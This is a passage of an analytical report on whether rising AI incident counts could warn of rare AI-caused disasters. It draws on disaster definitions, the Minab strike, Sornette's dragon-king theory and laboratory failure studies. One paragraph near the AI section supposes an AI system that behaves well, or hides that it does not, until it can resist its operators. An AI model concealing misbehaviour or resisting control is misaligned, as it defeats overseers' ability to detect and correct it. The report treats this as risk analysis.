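# Warning signs before a rare AI-caused disaster: accelerating incident rates and how far they can be trusted

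## What counts as a disaster, a precursor and a successful warning

A precursor is a measurable change that comes before an event and makes it more likely than usual. Seismologists have long searched for precursors of large earthquakes, and economists and physicists have long searched for precursors of stock market crashes. Some of these researchers, most notably the physicist Didier Sornette, hold that the largest events, which Sornette calls dragon-kings, tend to follow a recognisable acceleration. Whether similar precursors could warn of an AI-caused disaster is a newer question, and it is harder to answer because there are hardly any such disasters to learn from.

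The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). This 55% rise might be a sign that AI will soon kill a great many people, or destroy a great deal of money, in a single event, if small failures and large ones share causes. It might also mean only that more people use AI, or that more journalists write about it. To tell these possibilities apart, we first have to define a disaster and decide what would make a warning right.

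### Where the line for a disaster falls

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the terms used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to such harm. An AI disaster, the most severe category, is a serious incident that disrupts the working of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. That wording suits emergency planners, but it makes disasters hard to count because reasonable people can disagree about whether a community coped.

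California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, according to the copy archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York adopted the same two figures in its RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives that act's effective date as January 1, 2027. The threshold of 50 people is a choice, and an earlier draft of the Californian bill, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, set it at more than 100.

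SB 53 also adds conditions that suit a statute better than a study of precursors. The model must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, committed a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A small diagnostic program that killed 60 patients by misreading scans would meet none of these conditions, though most people would still call the deaths a disaster.

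The working definition uses California's thresholds. An AI-caused disaster is one event or linked episode that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in financial damage, with AI as a necessary cause. AI is a necessary cause if, without it, the event would not have happened or would have stayed below the thresholds. Unlike California's definition, this one excludes serious injuries, because deciding which injuries are serious takes a fresh judgement in every case. It also replaces California's test of material contribution, which a model could meet by helping with an attack that its human planners would have managed anyway. The necessary-cause test suits this report better because a sign of coming AI disasters should bear on events that would not occur without AI.

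### Why the number of past cases is close to zero

The hardest case so far is a US missile strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts range from 150 to 180, all far above the threshold. US commanders were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that draws on Anthropic's language model Claude, among other sources. Maven's contribution to this strike is disputed.

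In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts for missing public information about the school or failing to enter it in the targeting database. The compound around the school probably came from a list that the military had compiled over decades. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day and that some personnel trusted those recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

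These accounts conflict less than the headlines do. In both, the military's records were wrong about the building before Maven recommended anything. They disagree about whether the software's speed, which cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, deprived someone of the chance to notice the error. The necessary-cause test depends on the answer, which the public evidence doesn't settle. Albergotti thought that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, which suggests that the strike could have gone ahead without AI. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not know what role Claude played. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but even if he is right, that would not settle the question, because a person can approve a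 strike that nobody would have proposed without AI.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to the usual question of whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target. That question treats the software as a separate source of error, when it is one part of a larger arrangement of people, data and procedures. The objection seems right, and it means comparing the actual strike with a campaign that used no AI-assisted targeting. Such a campaign might well have been unable to hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. This strengthens the case that AI was a necessary cause, though a military compound might also have been near the top of a shorter target list.

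Incident databases also describe the strike inconsistently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes the targeting system as "reportedly implicated". The machine-written summary in *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor of AI news, states that an AI system "caused" a fatal error. Yet the same entry classifies the event as a hazard, on the ground that no direct harm has occurred. A count of incidents based on that classification would omit the strike, which killed more than 150 people.

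A second dispute is over what counts as AI. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 189 and 157 people. Attention focused on MCAS, an anti-stalling system that *Ethiopian Airlines crash* (Lefkow, 2019) describes as an automated safety feature. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so most engineers would not call it AI. The AI Incident Database still includes the crashes, and lists The Seattle Times' *Pilots struggled against Boeing's 737 MAX control system* (2018) among its reports.

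A strict reader therefore counts no AI-caused disasters, while a lenient one who admits Minab and both air crashes counts three. They disagree only about what caused these events and how to categorize them. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 100 would not change either count, because each event killed at least 150 people.

### What a warning has to get right

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in a given period, before considering any precursor. The base rate of AI-caused disasters is very uncertain because there have been at most a handful of cases, and perhaps none. This makes precursors hard to identify, since a precursor is by definition something that raises the chance of an event above its base rate.

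Suppose, for illustration, that the base rate were one disaster per hundred years, or about 1% in any one year, and that the chance rose to 5% in the year after some signal appeared. The signal would be a strong precursor, because it multiplies the chance by five. Yet about 95 of every hundred warnings based on it would be false alarms, meaning warnings that no disaster follows within the stated period. Whether to act on such a signal depends on how expensive and disruptive the response is. Nineteen false alarms for each correct warning may be acceptable if the response is an extra inspection, but far too many if it is switching off a country's AI services.

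The stated period matters as much as the signal. A forecaster who predicts "a disaster" with no date cannot be wrong. Lead time, the interval between the warning and the event, also has to fit the remedy. An hour is enough to halt trading on an exchange and useless for passing a law. A successful warning, then, names the kind of event and the period beforehand, the event follows, and the lead time leaves room to do something. Even that can be luck on a single occasion. Only over a run of warnings, with the false alarms and the disasters that came without warning on the books too, can anyone say that a method beats the base rate. (There is an unpleasant complication: if people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the record shows a false alarm.)

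It also matters whether the signal is an incident count or an incident rate. The count is the number of incidents in a period. The rate is the count divided by exposure, which is the amount of use that could have produced the incidents, such as miles driven by automated cars or tasks run by software agents. If agents run one million tasks in a year with 10 incidents, then four million tasks the next year with 20, the count doubles but the rate falls from 10 per million tasks to 5.

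The rate shows whether each use is becoming safer, but the expected number of disasters depends on both rate and exposure, so disasters can increase while the rate falls if use grows fast enough. As the example shows, a change in the count can't be read as a change in the rate, or the reverse. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database is a rise in the count, so if the use of AI grew by more than 55% over the same year, incidents per use went down.

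### Trend, acceleration and precursor

People who talk about "warning signs" in AI often confuse trends, accelerations and precursors. A trend is a sustained change in one direction, here more incidents each year. An acceleration is a rise in the growth rate. A precursor is a change that shifts the odds of a disaster. Trends and accelerations describe the shape of a curve, but calling either one a precursor means claiming a link between the curve and a disaster, which the curve alone can't establish.

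The invented monthly counts below illustrate the difference between a trend and an acceleration. Each series starts at 10 and reaches 60 in month 6.

| Pattern | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7, if the pattern holds | Monthly growth, months 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | falls from 100% to 20% |
| Exponential | 10 | 14 | 20 | 29 | 42 | 60 | 86 | stays at 43% |
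| Faster than exponential | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | no finite value | rises from 20% to 100% |

Linear growth adds the same number each month, so the percentage growth shrinks. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each month, so its growth rate and doubling time are constant, although in everyday speech it "accelerates" because the monthly additions get bigger. Here, "accelerating" means that the growth rate itself rises, which happens only in the bottom row. Its counts equal 60 divided by the months left until month 7. The first doubling, from 10 to 20, takes three months, the next takes a month and a half, and the one after that takes three quarters of a month. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before month 7, when the formula has no finite value. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. Real counts cannot become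 infinite, so the pattern has to break by then, and some researchers read the date as an estimate of when a crash or rupture will come.

For most of the six months, the faster-than-exponential row is the least alarming of the three. In month 4 it is at 20, while the linear row is at 40. All three rows start and end at the same values, so those values cannot show which pattern produced them. Likewise, the two annual totals of 233 and 362 show a rise but fit all three patterns equally well.

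An accelerating incident rate is not always a precursor. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days, and a new requirement like this can sharply increase the incident count even if the models are just as dangerous as before. A precursor can also be a single event rather than an accelerating trend. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. A staff cut happens once, but it could plausibly raise the odds of a deadly mistake. One strike can't show whether it did, because that would require knowing how often strikes go wrong with the specialists in place and how often without them.

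### Hindsight and foresight

Minab also illustrates why a retrospective test, which looks for signs before events already known, is weak evidence. After the strike, reporters found outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much trust in software. These findings may be accurate, but US forces struck more than 1,000 targets within the first 24 hours, and there is no public tally of how many other targets rested on old data or hasty review without a comparable result. Someone who works backwards from a disaster sees the signs that preceded it but misses the false alarms, where the same signs appeared and no disaster followed.

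An analyst who already knows the outcome can also choose which signal to examine, how far back to start and how large an event must be to count. Each choice can bias the result, even if the analyst is honest. If an analyst tries 20 unrelated signals, each with a one-in-twenty chance of lining up with the disaster by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

A prospective test prevents most of these problems. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster specifies the signal, the event and the time period, and then every warning counts, including those that prove wrong. Such tests are slow, especially for rare events. Retrospective work can still suggest which signals deserve a prospective test, and it can rule out a proposed signal that failed to appear before past disasters. But it cannot show that a warning would have worked for someone who did not know the outcome.

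Because there are few AI cases, most of the evidence has to come from other fields, and this report begins with those. It first covers the theoretical reasons why acceleration might precede the largest events. It then examines whether acceleration appears in controlled laboratory experiments and simulations, whether it appeared before past disasters, and whether anyone could have used it, which is tested with forecasts sealed in advance. Next, it calculates how many events are needed to support a claim about precursors. It then considers nuclear power and aviation, the closest industrial parallels, which have long records of near misses and few catastrophes. Finally, it turns to the evidence from AI itself: incident counts, case reports of misuse and of agents acting against instructions, and sudden jumps in what the systems can do.

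## Theory: why the largest disasters might be preceded by acceleration

Sornette's *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) makes the main theoretical case for warning signs of extreme events. The argument has four steps, and a reader can accept the early ones without the last.

The theory starts from power laws, in which the frequency of events falls as a fixed power of their size. Many systems follow this pattern, from earthquakes to wars. One of Sornette's examples is the theft of personal data, where the number of incidents with more than x victims falls roughly as x to the power −0.7. Thefts with more than a million victims are therefore about a fifth as common as thefts with more than 100,000, and the same ratio holds between ten million and a million. Because the ratio is the same at every scale, no particular size separates large events from small ones.

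Sornette then claims that some extremes, which he calls dragon-kings, lie far beyond the power law that fits the rest. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities imply. When a composite material snaps, it releases many times more energy than the largest of the cracks before it. Stock market crashes and, more controversially, some earthquakes also look like dragon-kings.

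The proposed cause is positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same. In a material under load, each crack shifts weight onto the intact parts and makes them more likely to crack. This feedback can bring a system to a tipping point, where a small disturbance has a very large effect. Sornette compares a market in this state to a ruler balanced upright on a finger. A slight draft may determine when the ruler falls, but it falls because its position is unstable.

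The final step is that feedback takes time to build and leaves measurable traces as it does, such as cracks that appear faster and faster or prices that climb at a rising rate. Warnings depend on this step, and it is the weakest of the four. An outlier with its own mechanism can still occur at random. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, concede that this happens when the size of the system alone determines its largest events, with no build-up from smaller ones. We could then estimate how often such events happen, but not when the next is due. Even where there is a build-up, Sornette claims only to predict the end of a financial bubble, which may be a plateau or a slow decline instead of a crash.

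### The case that nothing marks a great event in advance

The physicist Per Bak took the opposite view, which he usually illustrated with a pile of sand. If someone drops grains on it one at a time, the pile steepens until avalanches carry off as much sand as arrives, and then it stays in that state without anyone adjusting it. Bak called this self-organised criticality. Most avalanches are tiny, a few sweep the whole slope, and their sizes follow a power law. Each begins with a single grain, and whether it stops after ten grains or ten thousand depends on parts of the slope it hasn't reached yet. On this account, a great earthquake starts as a small one and keeps spreading. *A Comparative Study of Geoelectric Signals* states that in any such system, neither the size nor the time of the next avalanche is predictable after one has occurred.

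Nassim Taleb's black-swan theory also treats rare events with a large impact as unpredictable, and Sornette groups it with Bak's. But Bak's claim is about the system itself, while Taleb's is mostly about how little observers know. A crash that is a black swan to some people could therefore be a dragon-king to others who measured the right thing.

Sornette and Ouillon call the pessimistic view dangerous, because nobody can be responsible for a catastrophe that is a pure surprise. This is a reason to hope that catastrophes are predictable, but it isn't evidence that they are. Perez-Oregon, Angulo-Brown and Sarlis (2020) give a better reply in *Nowcasting Avalanches as Earthquakes and the Predictability of Strong Avalanches*. They tested a forecasting method that measures time by the number of events instead of by the clock, and rated its performance from acceptable to outstanding in cases that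 included a standard computer model of earthquakes. So large events can be partly predictable even in models close to Bak's sandpile. But a forecast can have skill without any acceleration beforehand, so this result gives little support to the last step of Sornette's argument.

Sornette argues that both views are right, but about different systems. His diagram covers systems with many parts that each build up strain, release it suddenly at a threshold and start again, as faults in the Earth's crust do. One axis is coupling, how strongly a release in one part pushes its neighbours towards their own thresholds. The other is heterogeneity, how much the parts differ. When coupling is weak or the parts are very different, cascades can stop at any size, and Bak's power law holds. Strong coupling between similar parts makes them synchronise and release their strain together, which produces dragon-kings.

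Epilepsy research on rats, in which a drug made neurons excite one another more strongly, gives the diagram some support. In nine rats on a low dose, seizure energies followed a power law. In nineteen rats on the highest dose they could tolerate, the energies also followed a power law, except that there were more very large seizures than it would give, and these recurred at fairly regular intervals. Regular timing would itself help a forecaster, but only after the first event or two.

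The diagram is qualitative, so it gives no numerical threshold between the two regimes. Sornette and Ouillon add that researchers must work out what coupling and heterogeneity mean in each system, and that some systems may depend on other quantities instead.

### How growth can reach infinity on a date

Suppose that R is the number of incidents per month. Exponential growth then follows the equation dR/dt = aR. Positive feedback can make the percentage growth rate rise with R as well:

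dR/dt = aR^(1+d), with d greater than 0

Dividing both sides by R^(1+d) and integrating from a starting value R₀ at time zero gives

R^(−d) = R₀^(−d) − a·d·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the time t_c = 1/(a·d·R₀^d). When R^(−d) is zero, R is infinite. Written in terms of the time left, the solution is

R(t) = [a·d·(t_c − t)]^(−1/d)

Johansen and Sornette (2001) point out in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any positive d is enough, however small. Each doubling takes 1/2^d as long as the one before.

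In an invented example, an incident rate starts at 10 a month and doubles after 8 months, then after another 4, 2 and 1 months, so the fourth doubling ends at month 15. If the pattern continues, the remaining doublings take half a month, a quarter, an eighth and so on. These add up to one month, which puts the singularity at month 16. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so d is 1. The table compares this curve with an exponential one that also starts with a doubling time of 8 months.

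| Month | Incidents per month, shrinking doubling time | Incidents per month, constant doubling time | 1 divided by the shrinking-doubling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 40 | 28 | 0.025 |
| 14 | 80 | 34 | 0.0125 |
| 15 | 160 | 37 | 0.00625 |
| 16 | no finite value | 40 | 0 |

The exponential curve takes about 133 months to reach a million incidents a month. The other curve reaches that rate seven minutes before the singularity, when it plainly no longer describes anything real. The date of the singularity is also easy to get wrong. An analyst who had seen only two doublings, and measured the second as taking five months instead of four, would put the singularity at month 21.

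Johansen and Sornette ran into both problems when they fitted curves of this kind to the world's population since the year 0. Growth had clearly been faster than exponential. But curves with assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the later acceleration, and a fit that left the date free gave 2078. Their preferred estimate, from more elaborate curves, was 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted this date as a change of regime. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1970, at 2.1% a year, so the acceleration ended some 80 years before the predicted date, without a catastrophe.

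### Formulas for the approach to failure

Much the same equation turns up in the study of breaking materials. Voight (1989), in *A Relation to Describe Rate-Dependent Material Failure*, proposed that metals, ice, concrete, rock and soil all follow one relation in the last stages before they fail:

acceleration = A × velocity^α

Velocity is the rate of change of something measurable, such as how far a slope has slipped, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. If R is the velocity and α is 1 + d, this is the previous section's equation, so whenever α is more than 1 it has a finite-time singularity, where the velocity becomes infinite. *Towards Landslide Predictions* describes this singularity in a hillside as the point where slow creep turns into collapse.

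When α equals 2, one divided by the velocity falls in a straight line over time. *Rate-based structural health monitoring using permanently installed sensors* describes how an engineer can plot this inverse, extend the line and read off the failure time where it meets zero. The values for the invented incidents in the last column of the table above also fall in a straight line, which reaches zero at month 16. But Voight's relation assumes roughly constant stress and temperature. If someone keeps adding weight to a beam at an increasing rate, the cracking may speed up only because of the added weight.

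Seismologists have a similar formula for the small earthquakes that precede a large one. Omori's law, from 1894, describes how aftershocks die away. The inverse Omori law runs the other way in time:

N(t) ∝ 1/(t_c − t)^p

N is the rate of foreshocks, t_c is the time of the main earthquake, and p is usually close to 1 or a little below it. If p is 1, foreshocks are ten times as frequent one day before the main earthquake as ten days before.

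The law is much less useful for forecasting than it looks. A single large earthquake has few foreshocks or none. *Mainshocks are Aftershocks of Conditional Foreshocks*, by Helmstetter, Sornette and Grasso, explains that the acceleration appears only when researchers align many sequences by the time of their main shocks and add them together. With at most a handful of AI-caused disasters, researchers would have almost no sequences to combine.

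Their paper also weakens the case for a link between acceleration and dragon-kings, although Sornette is one of its authors. In their computer model, any earthquake can trigger others, and earthquakes of all sizes follow the same rules. The model still produces the inverse Omori law, and the average acceleration is the same before earthquakes of any magnitude. Foreshocks in the model help predict further earthquakes, because a burst of activity makes them likelier, but they don't help predict how big the next one will be. Likewise, a rising rate of small AI incidents could mean that more incidents are coming, but not necessarily a disaster.

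### Why the oscillations would speed up

Real failures seldom accelerate smoothly. According to *Critical Ruptures*, a pure power law holds only in a narrow range just before a material breaks, which makes Voight's method impractical for prediction. A fit in that range tends to put the failure immediately after the last data point, because the latest burst of acceleration dominates it. The log-periodic power law singularity model, or LPPLS, adds oscillations so that analysts can use earlier data. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2026), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, write it as

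Ω(t) = A + {B + C cos[ω ln(t_c − t) − φ]} (t_c − t)^m

Ω is the quantity the analyst observes, such as the total displacement of a slope or the total number of earthquakes so far. The other letters, except the time t, are the seven parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t_c | critical time, when the rate of change would become infinite |
| m | how sharply the curve bends; between 0 and 1, Ω stays finite at t_c although its rate of change does not |
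| A | value of Ω at t_c |
| B | size and direction of the underlying trend (negative if Ω is rising) |
| C | size of the oscillations |
| ω | how closely the oscillations follow one another |
| φ | shift that sets where the peaks fall |

The oscillations speed up because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left, so each cycle uses up the same fraction of the time remaining. When ω is about 9, that fraction is one half, so a peak 16 months before t_c is followed by others at 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. One physical explanation is that a crack runs until it meets a stronger patch, then stops while the load on that patch builds up. As fewer strong patches remain, each takes on load faster, and the pauses get shorter. In the formula, the process looks the same at certain fixed magnifications, such as every doubling, but not at those in between, a property physicists call discrete scale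 invariance.

It is much less clear whether markets or AI systems have anything that corresponds to strong patches. The formula is also very flexible. Lei and colleagues accept values of ω from 2.5 to 25, so one cycle may take up from 22% to 92% of the time left. Because the formula has seven adjustable parameters, a good fit to past data is weak evidence that the mechanism is present.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

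A different body of theory predicts warning signs without any acceleration. It concerns systems that recover from small disturbances, such as a lake after a storm, and asks what happens as that ability wears away. The simplest model has a state x that changes as

dx/dt = r − x²

The number r describes outside conditions. While r is positive, x has a stable resting point at √r and an unstable one at −√r, below which x does not recover. As conditions worsen, r falls and the two points move closer together. At r = 0 they merge and vanish, and x then falls without limit. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation.

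Near the stable point, a small displacement y shrinks as dy/dt = −2√r·y. The return rate, 2√r, falls from 2 when r is 1 to 0.2 when r is 0.01, so recovery takes ten times as long. This is called critical slowing down. Similarly, a ball takes longer to roll back to the middle of a bowl as the bowl is flattened.

Nobody needs to push the ball on purpose to see this, because random jolts do it all the time. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, use the standard equation for a state that random jolts disturb and that then drifts back to its average. If k is the return rate and σ the strength of the jolts, the variance of the state settles at

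variance = σ²/(2k)

Substituting k = 2√r gives a variance of σ²/(4√r), which rises tenfold as r falls from 1 to 0.01. The autocorrelation between readings one unit of time apart, which measures how closely each reading resembles the previous one, rises from 0.14 to 0.82. The average state may hardly change beforehand. In AI, the equivalent might be an incident rate that is flat on average but swings more widely and takes longer to settle after each bad month.

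These signs can fail to appear before a collapse, or appear when no collapse follows. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model of prey under growing pressure from predators in which the variance falls before the population collapses. In another model, the variance and autocorrelation both rise, but the population declines smoothly without collapsing. The paper also cites a model of young fish, adult fish and predators in which the signs appear only in the numbers of young fish, and only if the random disturbances affect the young.

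### Disasters for which theory predicts no sign

Boettiger and Hastings list ways a system can collapse without the usual slowing down beforehand. The simplest is a large outside shock, such as a sudden surge in fishing that pushes a healthy fish stock past the point of recovery. Studying the stock beforehand would give no warning, because the cause is outside it. In practice, shocks and internal weakness often combine. Lei and Sornette's *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements* distinguishes outside stresses, such as rainfall, from damage that accumulates inside a slope. The same storm may bring down a weakened hillside but not a sound one.

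Chance alone can also tip a system, when a run of ordinary shocks happens to push in the same direction and carries it past its threshold while average conditions stay the same. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this kind of tipping "intrinsically unpredictable". Only the timing is unpredictable in this sense, because a system closer to its threshold is more likely to tip, and someone who knew the distance could tell that the risk was higher.

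Finally, conditions may change too fast. If r drops from 1 to below 0 in an afternoon, the variance has no time to rise. Ashwin and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the stable resting point never disappears but moves faster than the system can follow. In the simplest case, the system trails its resting point by a distance equal to the point's speed divided by the return rate, and it tips when that distance exceeds a safe limit. In a simple model of the Earth's climate, they changed one setting between the same two values at different speeds. The temperature recovered when the setting changed at 0.18 per year but ran away at 0.19. Some cases of this kind may be predictable, particularly those where the resting point moves at a steady pace, but there is no reason to expect methods that look for a loss of stability to work, because the resting point remains stable.

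### Which AI disasters could meet the assumptions

The case for applying these models to AI rests on reasoning alone, since there have been too few AI-caused disasters to check the results against. Some of the models' assumptions look doubtful for every kind of AI. Developers replace AI systems within months, so a trend measured over two years may cover several different systems. The load also varies, so a surge in use alone could make the incident count accelerate.

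Misuse fits the theory badly. A person who plans an attack with the help of AI chooses when to strike, so to those monitoring the AI system, the attack is close to an outside shock. Ten thousand small frauds do not put strain on the system the way cracks put strain on a beam, and they do not necessarily make a biological attack more likely. Attackers could create feedback by copying one another's successes, and a series of attacks might well accelerate as a result. But a group that attacks only once, with a new method, would leave no such series.

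How much warning an accident gives may depend on what fails. A flaw in a medical or industrial system may go unnoticed until a rare combination of inputs triggers it, and a faulty update may reach every hospital on the same morning. Slow erosion of oversight seems more likely to give warning. If staff check an AI system's work a little less each month, errors should take longer to find and correct, much as a ball takes longer to settle when its bowl becomes shallower. Hospitals could measure that delay directly, and it would probably be a more useful warning sign than the number of errors.

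The closest match is a cascading failure among AI agents, the programs that carry out tasks on their own. Agents that act on one another's output are coupled, and if many of them run on the same model they are also alike, which puts them in the part of Sornette's diagram where dragon-kings should appear. Suppose each failure triggers n others on average. If n is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − n) failures, which is 2 when n is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. An operator with good logs could see n rise gradually towards 1, but a single software update could also take it from 0.5 to 1.2 overnight. A cascade among programs that act within seconds would then leave very little lead time.

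Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, may or may not be preceded by acceleration, depending on how it happens. If people hand over decisions gradually, and each handover makes the next seem more natural, this positive feedback might cause the share of decisions that humans can still reverse to fall at an accelerating pace. AI that speeds up AI research might also create positive feedback, although it would accelerate capability, not harm. Alternatively, a system might behave well, or conceal that it does not, until it could successfully resist its operators. They might then see a flat or falling incident rate right up to the disaster.

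## Laboratory experiments and simulations

In laboratory experiments and simulations, researchers can choose which systems to push towards collapse and which to leave alone, and they can repeat the same test many times. This helps them estimate how often acceleration precedes a collapse and how often it occurs without one, which theory alone can't establish.

### Tanks, rock and paper

Much of the early evidence for LPPLS comes from rocket pressure tanks, which are metal spheres wrapped in carbon or Kevlar fibres. As the pressure rises, the wrapping cracks and gives off tiny bursts of sound, which sensors on the surface record. In *Critical Ruptures*, Johansen and Sornette analysed recordings from seven tanks that the manufacturer had filled with water until they burst, and found that the sound accelerated in all seven.

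Predicting the bursting pressure from the earlier part of a recording was much harder. A plain power law and the LPPLS formula both did badly. Only a more elaborate formula, which allows for an initial period of exponential growth, gave estimates that clustered around the true pressure for all but one tank. Even its advantage over a simple guess could be small. For one recording that stopped 17% below the bursting pressure, the formula was 12% off, while guessing that the tank was about to burst would have been 17% off.

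Sornette and Le Floc'h, in *Predictability of catastrophic events*, report far better results for six tanks built for the Ariane 5 rocket. Their predictions came within about 2% of the pressure at which each tank burst, but only two were blind tests, which is a very small sample. Some of this accuracy reflects how alike the tanks were. All six burst at between 99% and 108% of the design's theoretical burst pressure, so predicting that pressure for every tank would have been at most 8% off. The acoustic method was more accurate than that, and the manufacturer, where Le Floc'h worked, added it to the checks on new tanks.

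In both sets of tests the pressure rose steadily, so part of the acceleration could reflect the growing load. *Acoustic Emission Cascade Predicting Progression to Failure of Rock and Bone* (Bunger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by reanalysing tests in which six small granite beams bent under a constant load. The beams lasted from 35 seconds to about 50 hours. In each one, the cracking slowed over roughly the first 40% of its life and then sped up. Applying Voight's method to the rate at which each beam released sound energy gave a reasonable estimate of its failure time throughout the last 30% of its life. For the beam that lasted 50 hours, the estimate was within an hour of the actual failure time for the final 12 hours.

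All six beams failed roughly as the method implied, but the researchers made these calculations years after the beams broke. They also tried several measures of the sound and kept the one that gave the clearest results. Two of the beams produced marked early bursts of cracking that sped up and then died away, which an engineer watching live could have mistaken for signs of imminent failure. The same team applied the method to two tests on a piece of human skull, where it would have given 30 to 70 seconds' warning of a fracture, long enough for a surgeon to loosen a clamp. However, the team had selected those two tests because the bone broke after a delay.

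The timing of small failures may be a more useful warning sign than acceleration. In *Early Prediction of Creep Failure via Bayesian Inference of Evolving Barriers*, Verano-Espitia, Mäkinen and colleagues (2026) pulled 39 sheets of paper with a constant force until they tore. When the researchers measured only how far a sheet had stretched, they could predict the failure time only once about 10% of its life remained. In one test, a brief spike in the stretching halfway through made this method predict almost immediate failure. When they used the timing of tiny cracks in the sheet, their estimates were roughly right after only 10% of its life, while the stretching was still slowing down. But this second method starts from assumptions about how many cracks a sheet produces and how their timing varies, and the researchers took some of these from earlier tests on paper.

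A rule that works for any material would be more useful, and Lei and Sornette (2026) propose one in *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems*. Using data from rock, glass, paper and composite samples, and from landslides, rockfalls and glaciers, they found that the time to failure is about 1.53 times the time the material takes to reach its slowest deformation. The pattern holds over lifetimes that differ by a factor of 100,000, but an error of 50% is hard to see on so wide a scale. One basalt sample deformed most slowly after 710 minutes, so the rule predicts failure at 1,086 minutes, but the sample lasted 1,480. For the paper samples that Verano-Espitia and colleagues tested, the ratio is about 1.2.

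### Seizures and starving predators

The rat experiments described earlier tested dragon-king theory more directly, because the experimenters controlled the coupling. In *Epileptic Seizures*, Osorio, Frei and colleagues (2007) used the theory to predict the excess of very large seizures before testing for it in the rats on the highest dose.

This result supports the claim that strong coupling produces dragon-kings, but not that acceleration precedes them. Many of the seizures began about 13 seconds apart. The activity before a seizure rose and fell at regular intervals, whereas LPPLS requires shrinking intervals. Osorio and colleagues also studied 60 people with epilepsy and found that, averaged over thousands of events, a seizure was more likely than usual in the half hour before another one. They reported no forecast of any individual seizure, in rats or in people.

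Every tank, beam and sheet of paper in those experiments broke, so the results can't give a false-alarm rate for systems that survive. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, included survivors. They kept a single-celled predator, *Didinium nasutum*, in small tubes and fed each population about 300 prey a day. They then reduced the food for 26 populations to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days, and all 26 died out. Another 11 populations kept getting the full amount.

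To look for warning signs, Clements and Ozgul used a method that the ecologists Drake and Griffen had proposed. It expresses several indicators, such as autocorrelation and relative variability, on a common scale and adds them together. A warning occurs when the total rises one or two standard deviations above its own running average. The choice of threshold made a large difference:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | What the warnings achieved |
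|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | over 50% | came up to 16 days before the tipping point |
| Two standard deviations | about 10% | caught up to 65% of collapses |

The most reliable combination of indicators included the size of the predators, which changed as they starved. This suggests that measuring the strain on a system directly helps, if someone knows what the strain does to it. However, the researchers tried 127 combinations on the same 37 populations, so the best one would probably do worse on new populations. They also warn that even in a stable population, an indicator will cross a fixed threshold if monitoring continues long enough. Anyone who monitors AI incidents for years would have to raise the threshold, and would then miss more real signals.

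### Why a good fit proves little

*Generalized q-Analysis of Log-Periodicity* points out that most of the evidence for oscillations that speed up in breaking materials comes from fitting a formula that already contains them. In *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026) used two kinds of simulation to examine how useful such a fit is.

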